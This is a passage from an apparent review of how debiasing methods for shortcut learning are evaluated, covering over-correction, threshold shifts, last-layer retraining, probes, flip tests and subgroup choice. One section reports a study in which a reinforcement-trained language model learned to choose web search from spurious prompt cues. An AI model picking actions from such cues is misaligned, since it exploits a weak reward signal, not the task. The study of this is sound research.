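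Choosing checkpoints by conflicting accuracy makes over-correction more likely. *BiasEdit* compares this practice, which it attributes to several earlier studies, with choosing checkpoints by accuracy on validation data that resemble the training set. The table shows its Waterbirds results for training sets without conflicting images. Each cell gives aligned accuracy, then conflicting accuracy.

| Method | Chosen on data like the training set | Chosen by conflicting test accuracy |
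|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 95.1% / 21.7% | 93.7% / 34.2% |
| LfF | 83.5% / 39.9% | 63.6% / 71.6% |
| SelecMix | 84.2% / 54.7% | 27.9% / 83.7% |
| BiasEdit | 91.5% / 58.3% | 83.1% / 69.0% |

SelecMix would win the second comparison by 12 points on conflicting accuracy alone. But it classifies only 28% of the aligned birds correctly, and its average over the two halves is 55.8%, compared with 63.9% for vanilla training. A gap this wide between the halves must come largely from using the background in reverse, which means predicting the class that usually appears on the other background.

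### How a reversed benchmark misled a research field

The best-documented case of over-correction comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. Models often guess from the wording alone, because the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" is yes. The VQA-CP benchmark was meant to penalise such guessing. It groups the questions of an older dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words, then splits them so that the usual answers to each type differ between training and test.

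Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, noticed that answer frequencies in training and test are roughly inverse to each other. If yes is the common answer to a type of question in training, no is common in the test. They built some deliberately useless methods to show how much a model can gain from this. One ignores the photograph, counts how often each answer occurs for each question type in training, and draws answers at random in proportion to the reciprocals of those counts.

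The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test set and on 8,000 held-out training questions. Open questions are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

| Method | Yes/no, test | Yes/no, held-out | Open, test | Open, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 25.9 | 70.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 83.3 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary trained network | 43.0 | 79.5 | 44.0 | 55.7 |
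| Same, with top answer masked | 82.4 | 44.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Same, with random-image penalty | 83.9 | 64.2 | 44.2 | 50.5 |

On yes/no questions, inverted guessing beat every published method in Teney and colleagues' comparison, the best of which scored 72.8%. Masking the top answer, so that the network always gives its second choice, nearly doubled its yes/no score on the test set but cut the score on held-out questions by 35 points. Part of the test gain probably came from choosing the training epoch by test accuracy, which the researchers did to follow the usual practice.

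The random-image penalty resembles methods that researchers had seriously proposed. It pairs each question with an unrelated photograph and penalises the network for giving the correct answer a high score, since the photograph doesn't support that answer. With a strong penalty, overall test accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but accuracy on open questions hardly changed. Almost all of the gain came from questions that a model can answer by inverting the training frequencies. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on open questions by 2 points and lowered it by about the same amount on held-out ones. Teney and colleagues consider this result more likely to indicate real progress.

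Researchers had missed this because they usually checked for side effects by retraining each method on VQA v2 and measuring its accuracy there. That dataset has a more even mix of answers, so inverting them has little effect. With the strong penalty, the retrained network lost 2.7 points compared with the ordinary one, while the network trained on VQA-CP lost 10.5 points on held-out questions. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and reporting open questions separately.

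Open questions are harder to exploit because avoiding one answer still leaves over a thousand others. Similarly, a Colored MNIST classifier that only avoided the digit usually paired with a colour would have to guess among the other nine, and would get about 11% of conflicting images right. Over-correction is therefore mainly a danger in two-class tasks such as Waterbirds and BFFHQ, especially if the test set leaves out the aligned samples.

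### Moving the decision threshold

A two-class classifier usually computes a score and predicts one class if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it predict that class more often, which raises accuracy in every group of that class and lowers it in every group of the other, without changing what the network has learned.

This can greatly improve worst-group accuracy if the worst group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. Suppose a classifier scores each portrait for blond hair and predicts blond if the score exceeds a threshold. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each group's average score is 1.8 for blond hair or −1.8 for dark hair, with 0.6 added for women and subtracted for men. The group shares in the table are invented but roughly like those in CelebA.

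| | Share of images | Threshold 1 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 14% | 91.9% | 99.2% |
| Blond men | 1% | 57.9% | 88.5% |
| Dark-haired women | 44% | 98.6% | 88.5% |
| Dark-haired men | 41% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Average accuracy | | 97.8% | 94.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 57.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct share of "blond" predictions | | 96% | 73% |

A threshold of 1 is close to the best for average accuracy. Lowering it to 0 raises worst-group accuracy by 31 points, which would look impressive in a debiasing paper. But women still score 1.2 higher than men with the same hair. Changing only gender would now change the prediction for 10.7% of the images, up from 6.3%, so the decisions depend more on gender than before.

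Accuracy over all conflicting images moves the other way in this example, falling from 97.7% to 88.5%, because dark-haired women are by far the larger of the two conflicting groups. Shifting the threshold can therefore make the same network look less biased by one measure and more biased by the other.

If the core feature moves the average score by $c$ in either direction and the attribute moves it by $a$, the best worst-group accuracy a single threshold can reach is $\Phi(c-a)$. In the example, where hair moves the score three times as much as gender, this is 88.5%. If both moved it equally, the best would be 50%. A threshold shift therefore can't repair a classifier that does badly on conflicting samples of both classes. Repairing it takes a correction that depends on the attribute, like the logit correction described earlier, and such a correction does reduce the attribute's influence.

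Shifted thresholds may explain part of many published gains. Balancing classes during training has much the same effect as moving the threshold and makes no use of the spurious attribute, yet it was one of the simple methods that did well in the study by Idrissi and colleagues. A vanilla network with its threshold tuned on the same validation data would be an informative baseline, since a debiasing method that cannot beat it may have done little more than shift the threshold.

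### A new last layer on the same representation

The last layer of a network turns the output of the earlier layers, called the representation, into class scores. If a researcher replaces only this layer, the representation contains as much information about the spurious attribute as before, even if accuracy on bias-conflicting samples changes.

DFR works this way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, present a newer method, CHORD, that needs no group labels. It starts from a vanilla network, freezes everything below the last layer and proceeds as follows:

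1. It looks for samples whose features lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of their own. It does this in the network's own representation and in those of several other pretrained networks.
2. For each resulting split of the data, it rescales the features of the original network so as to shrink the difference between the outlying samples and the rest of their class.
3. It keeps the outliers that return to their own class after the rescaling, since these are likely to be conflicting samples.
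4. It trains a new last layer on rescaled features, with half of each batch drawn from these samples.

The rescaling multiplies each feature by a constant and adds another. If the last layer is linear, the same numbers can go into its weights, because

$$W\left(s\odot(z-c)+c\right)+\beta=\left(W\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\right)z+\text{constant}.$$

Here $z$ is the representation, $s$ and $c$ define the rescaling ($\odot$ multiplies feature by feature), and $W$ and $\beta$ are the weights and offsets of the new layer. The finished classifier is therefore equivalent to the vanilla network with a different last layer. The table compares the two.

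| Dataset | Vanilla, average | Vanilla, worst group | CHORD, average | CHORD, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| CheXpert | 89.8% | 31.2% | 81.6% | 71.4% |

A 42-point gain on CelebA therefore required no change to the representation. This means that worst-group accuracy does not measure how much a network's features encode the shortcut, and that vanilla training had learned the core feature much better than its score indicated.

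Some of the CelebA gain may also come from a threshold shift. CHORD gives both classes equal total weight among the samples it emphasises, so blond faces make up a larger share of the new layer's training than of the old one's. Li and colleagues did not include a vanilla network with a retuned threshold in their comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### When debiasing makes the shortcut easier to extract

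Retraining the whole network changes the representation, but the new representation may encode the shortcut more clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied the language model BERT on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence entails another. In the training data, entailment often occurs with word overlap, meaning that all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The HANS challenge set contains pairs that overlap without entailment, so it serves as a conflicting test set.

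They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several debiasing methods that rely on a weak model trained to capture the shortcut. A product of experts adds the weak model's log-probabilities to those of the main model during training, so the main model gains little by learning the shortcut too. The debiased focal loss gives less weight to samples that the shortcut already solves. It multiplies each sample's loss by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a constant.

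Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the main model's representation alone whether a pair of sentences overlaps. They measured how many bits were needed to transmit the right answers with the probe's help. Half the pairs in the probe's data overlap, so transmitting the answers without help takes one bit per pair. Compression is the number of bits without help divided by the number with it, and a higher value means that the overlap is easier to extract. The table gives some of their results, where a subsequence is an overlap in which the second sentence's words also appear in the same order in the first.

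| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Overlap is easiest to extract from the best-scoring models in the table. With the debiased focal loss, the probe needs about 0.20 bits per pair, compared with 0.31 after ordinary fine-tuning. The relation isn't perfect, since confidence regularisation had a compression of 4.6 for overlap but a HANS accuracy of only 53.2%. HANS accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points for ordinary fine-tuning on overlap. But all the debiased models in the comparison had higher compression than the ordinary one, which suggests that debiasing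 had not removed the shortcut from their features.

The result does not prove that the debiased models still rely on overlap. A probe detects information in the representation, but the last layer may ignore that information or use it sensibly. A model may need to recognise overlapping pairs to avoid taking overlap as proof of entailment, which could explain why the debiased models encode overlap more clearly.

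### Evidence that the representation does matter

The experiments on coloured digits by Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that models with higher worst-group accuracy rely less on the shortcut. Models with low worst-group accuracy had representations that carried a lot of information about colour. Under strong bias, JTT reached a higher worst-group accuracy than vanilla training, and its representations carried much information about the digit and little about the colour.

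Correct-N-Contrast first trains a standard network with regularisation and uses its predictions as a stand-in for the spurious attribute. A second network then learns similar representations for samples of the same class that the first network predicted differently, and dissimilar representations for samples of different classes that received the same prediction. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for JTT.

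The theorem behind the method fits both sets of findings. Suppose a bird's representation changes by a vector $\delta$ when its background changes. For a class with weight vector $w$ in the last layer, the score then changes by

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|\,\|\delta\|.$$

If $\delta$ is small, the background can't affect the score much, so bringing the representations of different groups together protects the worst group. A small $\delta$ isn't necessary, though, because the background also has no effect on the score when $w$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, however large $\delta$ is. A well-chosen last layer can achieve this without changing the representation.

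On CelebA, Correct-N-Contrast reshapes the representation and has a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, while CHORD leaves it frozen and has 89.1%. Their average accuracies are also within one percentage point of each other. A reader could not tell from these scores alone which method had changed the network's features.

The disagreement about extractability may come from differences between the tasks. The colour of a digit is useless once a network can read the digit, so a better network can discard it. Word overlap is harder to discard because comparing two sentences depends on which words they share. The studies also used different methods and measures of information, so neither result is likely to hold for debiasing in general.

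### Costs that the score leaves out

A method can also raise worst-group accuracy while lowering accuracy elsewhere. *BiasEdit* reports a test on CelebA where the task is to recognise whether a person is smiling. In the training data, smiling correlates with being female and with being young, so there are two spurious attributes. The table shows average accuracy on test data with the same correlations, followed by worst-group accuracy.

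| Method | Accuracy on data like the training set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 96.6% | 46.9% |
| LfF | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| DisEnt | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| SoftCon | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| BiasEdit | 96.5% | 63.4% |

LfF raises worst-group accuracy by 4 points but lowers accuracy on ordinary data by 34. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would make this look like an improvement. With BiasEnsemble, the network does worse than chance on data that mostly follow the training correlation, probably another case of over-correction. Such losses are avoidable, since SoftCon and BiasEdit raise worst-group accuracy with almost no drop in average accuracy.

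On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, CHORD more than doubles worst-group accuracy but raises the overall error rate from 10.2% to 18.4%. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the extra errors are mostly false alarms, which make the hospital pay for more follow-up examinations, or mostly missed cases, which leave patients untreated.

Accuracy within groups is also a poor guide to how far a user can trust a particular prediction. In the invented hair example, the threshold shift lowered the classifier's precision, the share of portraits it called blond that were blond, from 96% to 73%. Dark-haired women are so numerous that an error rate of 11.5% among them produces many false predictions of blond hair. Precision depends on group sizes, which worst-group accuracy ignores.

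### When correct behaviour is enough

Defenders of these scores can reply that users care about predictions, not representations. If a classifier gets 89% of blond men right, it makes no difference to users whether its earlier layers encode gender. This is a good reply to the finding about the last layer, because a shortcut that the last layer ignores does no harm as long as nobody changes that layer. Retraining only that layer also takes far less computing than retraining the whole network. Li and colleagues needed 14 seconds on CelebA, not counting the vanilla training and feature extraction.

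The reply is weaker against over-correction, which is a fault in behaviour. A network that classifies 84% of conflicting birds correctly but only 28% of aligned ones is of little use to someone who photographs mostly ordinary scenes. The threshold shift may be useful to someone who wants similar accuracy for every group, even though the network has learned nothing new.

Correct behaviour on a test set is enough if the classifier will meet the same groups in use, the tester has measured every group, and overall accuracy and precision are acceptable at the group sizes expected in use. The classifier must also stay unchanged after testing, because reusing its representation for another task or training a new last layer on biased data may bring the shortcut back. Debiasing might make this easier in the language models studied by Mendelson and Belinkov, because word overlap would be easier for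 a new layer to extract than it was before debiasing.

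## Testing reliance by changing the shortcut, and what group labels miss

A more direct test of reliance is to change only the shortcut in an input and see whether the prediction changes. In the bird task, a researcher would paste the same bird onto the other kind of background. The flip rate is the share of test images for which the predicted label changes:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\right].$$

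Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is one of $n$ images, $x_i'$ is the same image with the other value of the spurious attribute, and the bracket equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise.

Conflicting accuracy usually compares different images. Gulls photographed in a forest may be smaller or partly hidden, so even a classifier that ignores the background could do worse on them. In a flip test, the bird is the same in both pictures, so its difficulty can't explain a change in the prediction.

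The two measures can disagree even if every bird appears on both backgrounds. The table gives invented results for 100 birds and three classifiers.

| Classifier | Right on both backgrounds | Right only on the usual one | Right only on the unusual one | Wrong on both | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 84 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 98% | 84% | 14% |
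| C | 74 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 84% | 84% | 20% |

Classifier A never uses the background but is mediocre at recognising birds, so it has the lowest conflicting accuracy. Classifier C has no gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, yet changing the background changes its answer for one bird in five. The gap is zero because C chooses the class that matches the background for some of these birds and the opposite class for equally many others. In a two-class task, the flip rate is the sum of the third and fourth columns and the gap is their difference, so the flip rate is never smaller than the gap.

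Like a small gap, a low flip rate is informative only alongside accuracy, since a classifier that calls every bird a landbird never flips.

### Planted shortcuts in pictures of ships

In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) compared the flip rate with worst-group accuracy on shortcuts they had planted. Their networks had to separate two classes of ship by the superstructure, the part above the deck. A red or blue tint on the hull matched the class 90% of the time in training and was unrelated to it in the test data. They trained networks with five methods, then recoloured the hulls and counted how many correct predictions flipped.

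They repeated this with a coloured background and with a small watermark. Across 35 combinations of shortcut, method and random start, the correlation between flip rate and worst-group accuracy was −0.97. In a second experiment the shortcut was a whole hull, grafted from one of two other ships, and the correlation was −0.94 across 45 combinations. The table gives averages in per cent. Subsampling means dropping training images until all groups are the same size.

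| Method | Tinted hull: worst group | Tinted hull: flip rate | Grafted hull: worst group | Grafted hull: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.3 | 38.9 | 19.7 | 56.3 |
| Subsampling | 42.0 | 33.5 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
| JTT | 41.0 | 34.3 | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Group DRO | 60.0 | 19.6 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| DFR | 73.0 | 12.0 | 65.3 | 12.3 |

The watermark served as a null test. It was too small for the networks to learn, so a valid measure of reliance on it should be close to zero. The flip rate for the watermark was 8% after vanilla training and 2% after DFR, compared with 39% and 12% for the tinted hull.

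Mohammad and Younis also planted shortcuts of three strengths in photographs of cars:

| Shortcut | Colour matches the class in training | Vanilla: worst group | Vanilla: flip rate | DFR: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tint on all painted parts (strong) | 95% | 9% | 82% | 8% |
| Tint on the background (medium) | 90% | 47% | 30% | 5% |
| Watermark in a corner (weak) | 85% | 74% | 5% | 2% |

The flip rate follows the intended order. But the three shortcuts differ in size and position as well as in how often they match the class, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the conflicting ratio.

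### How much the agreement proves

A strong correlation was almost bound to appear in these experiments. The conflicting test images differ from the aligned ones only by the edit that the flip test makes. Mohammad and Younis count flips among images that the network first got right. If the tint only ever pulls predictions towards its usual class, then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{A_{\text{aligned}}-A_{\text{conflicting}}}{A_{\text{aligned}}+A_{\text{conflicting}}}.$$

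If we assume that aligned accuracy is 95% for every method and use worst-group accuracy in place of conflicting accuracy, the formula predicts flip rates of 44% for vanilla training and 13% for DFR on the tinted hulls. These are close to the measured rates of 39% and 12%.

The agreement supports both measures in this clean setting. If aligned and conflicting test images differ only in the shortcut, low conflicting accuracy indicates reliance on the shortcut, and a flip test adds little.

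In a control that comes closer to an independent check, Mohammad and Younis replaced hulls with one from a class of ship that the networks had never seen. This flipped 23% of predictions after vanilla training and 12% after DFR, compared with 79% and 8% for swaps between the two hulls used in training. The two flip rates had an average correlation of 0.73 across methods, so the test detects more than a memory of two particular hulls, though less reliably.

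The measures may still disagree on natural shortcuts. A natural shortcut may consist of many small features, only some of which an edit changes. Natural conflicting images may also be harder, which lowers conflicting accuracy but not necessarily the number of flips. There is also no known answer to check the measures against. On a natural task with 26 types of ship, Mohammad and Younis found that the hull accounted for about 46% of a network's sensitivity to ship parts. Methods without group labels, including JTT and LfF, did not detectably lower the hull's share. But some types do have distinctive hulls, so part of this reliance may be legitimate.

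Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report results on Waterbirds that suggest worst-group accuracy can improve greatly while reliance on the background falls much less. They compare a network's prediction for a picture with its prediction after removing the background cue, and calculate how much of the cue's influence remains. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 91.0%, but this residual fell only from 0.89 to 0.64. DFR had slightly lower worst-group accuracy, at 89.8%, and a slightly lower residual, at 0.61. These residuals are hard to interpret because Wang and Lu define the measure for networks that include their own correction step, and by that definition any network without the step should score exactly 1.

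### A shortcut that changes the action but not the answer

Flip tests also work where the shortcut affects something other than the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that could search the web or run Python code while answering a question. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually call for code.

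In training, they added a cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics questions. The cue was a tag that looked like the source entry of a web index, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction about how to format the answer. They then gave the model the same mathematics questions with and without the cue. A mathematics question with the cue is in effect a bias-conflicting sample. If the model searches more often when the cue is present, it has learned to use the cue to choose its tool.

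The table shows how often the model searched, as a percentage, first with the cue and then without it. The mathematics training questions come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school problems.

| Cue | DeepMath: searches | GSM8K: searches | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | 22.6 / 2.7 | 40.1 / 0.9 | 83.0 / 84.4 |
| Format instruction | 23.4 / 1.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 | 81.6 / 93.4 |
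| Reference tag | 9.5 / 1.8 | 21.3 / 1.2 | 86.4 / 89.2 |

On GSM8K, the web index tag raised the search rate by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The model could make a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem, so accuracy on conflicting questions barely reflected the shortcut. The format instruction caused fewer extra searches but a larger loss of accuracy. In a model trained without cues, adding any of the three cues raised the search rate on GSM8K by less than 2 points.

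Yang and colleagues tied programming cues to the mathematics questions, but these cues had little effect on how often the model ran code for factual questions. They suggest that a cue becomes a shortcut to a tool only once the model can use that tool well. During training, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming cues tied to the factual questions raised searches on mathematics questions by at most 3.5 points. The explanation based on competence is tentative because the study compared only two tasks, which differ in many ways.

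They also varied the strength of the correlation for the format instruction. The first column of the table shows what share of the training questions with the cue were factual.

| Correlation | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect nearly disappears between 80% and 70%, whereas conflicting accuracy in the image experiments changed gradually with the conflicting ratio. However, each row comes from a single training run, so the threshold could differ in other runs. The results at 50% and 60% suggest that differences of about 2 points can arise by chance, much less than the 12-point drop on DeepMath.

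Rewarding only the final answer leaves the choice of tool unsupervised. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, the cues raised the search rate by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall.

### When there is a second shortcut

Groups are defined only by labelled attributes. If the pictures contain a second, unlabelled shortcut, each group mixes examples where that shortcut helps with examples where it misleads, and the group's accuracy is an average over both kinds.

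The UrbanCars dataset shows this. The task is to tell two kinds of car apart in composite pictures, where both the background and an object next to the car are spurious attributes. The dataset comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, who are not the team behind CHORD. As Mertia and colleagues summarise it, the paper found that mitigating one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

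Mertia and colleagues also tested the debiasing steps from their BFFHQ comparison on UrbanCars. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the linear classifier on CLIP's features. The last three columns give accuracy for the worst group with an unusual background, with an unusual object and with both.

| Debiasing step | Overall | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
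| RoboShot | 72.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 8.1 |
| FairerCLIP | 50.8 | 9.7 | 41.9 | 8.1 |
| PRISM | 61.5 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 11.3 |

The first row shows how incomplete labels can overstate worst-group accuracy. The percentages fit a test set with 62 pictures for every combination of car, background and object, with the two kinds of object pooled in the background column. A researcher who had labelled only the backgrounds would therefore report a worst-group accuracy of about 69%, although accuracy on cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object is 39%. If the same kind of car is worst in all three columns, the classifier gets about 98% right when only the background is unusual and 92% when only the object is, so nearly all of its failures occur when both are unusual.

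All four debiasing steps did worse than no debiasing on every measure. The language model that suggests attributes to PRISM, PRISM-mini and RoboShot may not have identified an object pasted next to the car as a shortcut. But naming both shortcuts for PRISM and PRISM-mini raised their accuracy in the last column only to 17.7% and 21.0%, well below 38.7%.

Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for background and object in CLIP's features overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. But in the table, accuracy fell for both shortcuts, rather than improving for one at the expense of the other. Their other explanation, that the steps also remove information about the car, fits better with the large drop in overall accuracy.

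The ranking also depends on how the classifier decides. When it uses text descriptions of the classes instead of a trained linear layer, FairerCLIP reaches 58.1% in the hardest group and SEM reaches 61.3%, both better than the linear classifier without debiasing. The finding therefore applies only to particular combinations of debiasing step and classifier. Mertia and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which reached 81.2%, so an independent replication would be useful.

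### Choosing the wrong groups

A researcher who has labels for several attributes still has to decide which ones should define the groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, show that an obvious choice can be wrong. Their setting is based on a chest X-ray model that was less accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help, because the model was relying on chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

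They reproduced this structure in four datasets. Each has a label, a shortcut that matches the label in 87.5% of training samples, and a second attribute that is not correlated with the label. The shortcut matches the label in 95% of samples with one value of the second attribute and in 80% of samples with the other. In the handwritten digit dataset, the task is to tell even digits from odd ones, the shortcut is the background color (black or white), and the second attribute is the digit's color (red or green).

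After vanilla training, accuracy on unbiased test digits was 69.8%. It differed by 19.4 points between red and green digits, but by only 0.8 points between black and white backgrounds. Someone comparing these gaps would suspect the digit's colour rather than the background, which was the actual shortcut. The background gap is small because each background appears with both even and odd digits, so its group contains equal numbers of aligned and conflicting samples, and their accuracies average out. To reveal the problem, groups must combine the shortcut with the label. The comparison was less misleading on chest X-rays, where the gap was 22.0 points between shortcut values and 5.2 points between the sexes.

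Alloula and colleagues then applied group DRO and resampling with different groups. The table gives averages over both methods and all four datasets. Both columns measure fairness between the values of the second attribute, such as red and green.

| Groups used in training | Lower of the two accuracies | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
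| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, second attribute and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the attribute that showed the disparity was no better than grouping at random. The differences between the first four rows are smaller than the variation between runs, but the improvement in the last two is clear. Balancing the backgrounds worked better for making accuracy more equal between red and green digits.

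This is because reweighting changes how much each group counts but not what it contains. If red even digits nearly always have a black background, giving that group more weight doesn't change the proportion of black backgrounds within it. A method can weaken the correlation only if its groups separate aligned from conflicting samples. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the unbiased test distribution, and this distance predicted performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. The calculation requires knowing the shortcut and the test distribution, which is rarely possible outside such experiments.

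### When the edit changes more than the shortcut

A flip test avoids the problem of mixed groups, but it depends on the quality of the edit. Pasting a bird onto a new background can leave visible seams, and a network may react to these instead of the background. This effect can be large. In Mohammad and Younis's raw results on natural ships, swapping one of six ship parts for the same part from a ship of another class flipped 18% of predictions on average. Swapping in the part from a ship of the same class, which should make no difference, still flipped about 12%. They subtract the second rate from the first, which removes about two thirds of the apparent reliance. The subtraction assumes that both kinds of swap disturb the picture equally, which is plausible but hard to verify.

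Cue-conflict tests, a related method, give an image two contradictory cues and record which one the classifier follows. In a well-known example by Geirhos and colleagues, networks saw pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. The networks mostly followed the texture and people the shape, and many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three flaws in the design:

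- The texture images also carried colours and pieces of outline, so following them did not have to mean following texture.
- Texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the picture than the shape had.
- People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the classes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also object to the inference itself, because a classifier may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on it in ordinary pictures. The ship experiments show how far preference and dependence can differ. The hull accounted for nearly half of the network's sensitivity, but when Mohammad and Younis combined the hull of one class with the superstructure of another, the network chose the hull's class only 4.8% of the time.

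Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

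However, shuffling is a stronger edit than smoothing. By the paper's measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between pieces that no natural photograph contains. A network that depended equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling. A newer training recipe raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after shuffling to 62%. That comparison is more reliable than the one between texture and shape because the edit was the same for both networks.

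Flip tests need no group labels, but someone still has to suspect the shortcut and find a way to edit it. When there are several shortcuts, changing one at a time may not be enough. If the accuracies inferred for UrbanCars are right, changing only the background or only the object in a typical picture would flip few predictions, but changing both would flip most of them for the worse-classified kind of car. Mohammad and Younis avoid this problem by trying all 64 combinations of their six ship parts, but the number doubles with each added part, and they consider about eight parts the practical limit. Their method also needs rigid objects seen from a consistent angle, which rules out most photographs of people and animals.
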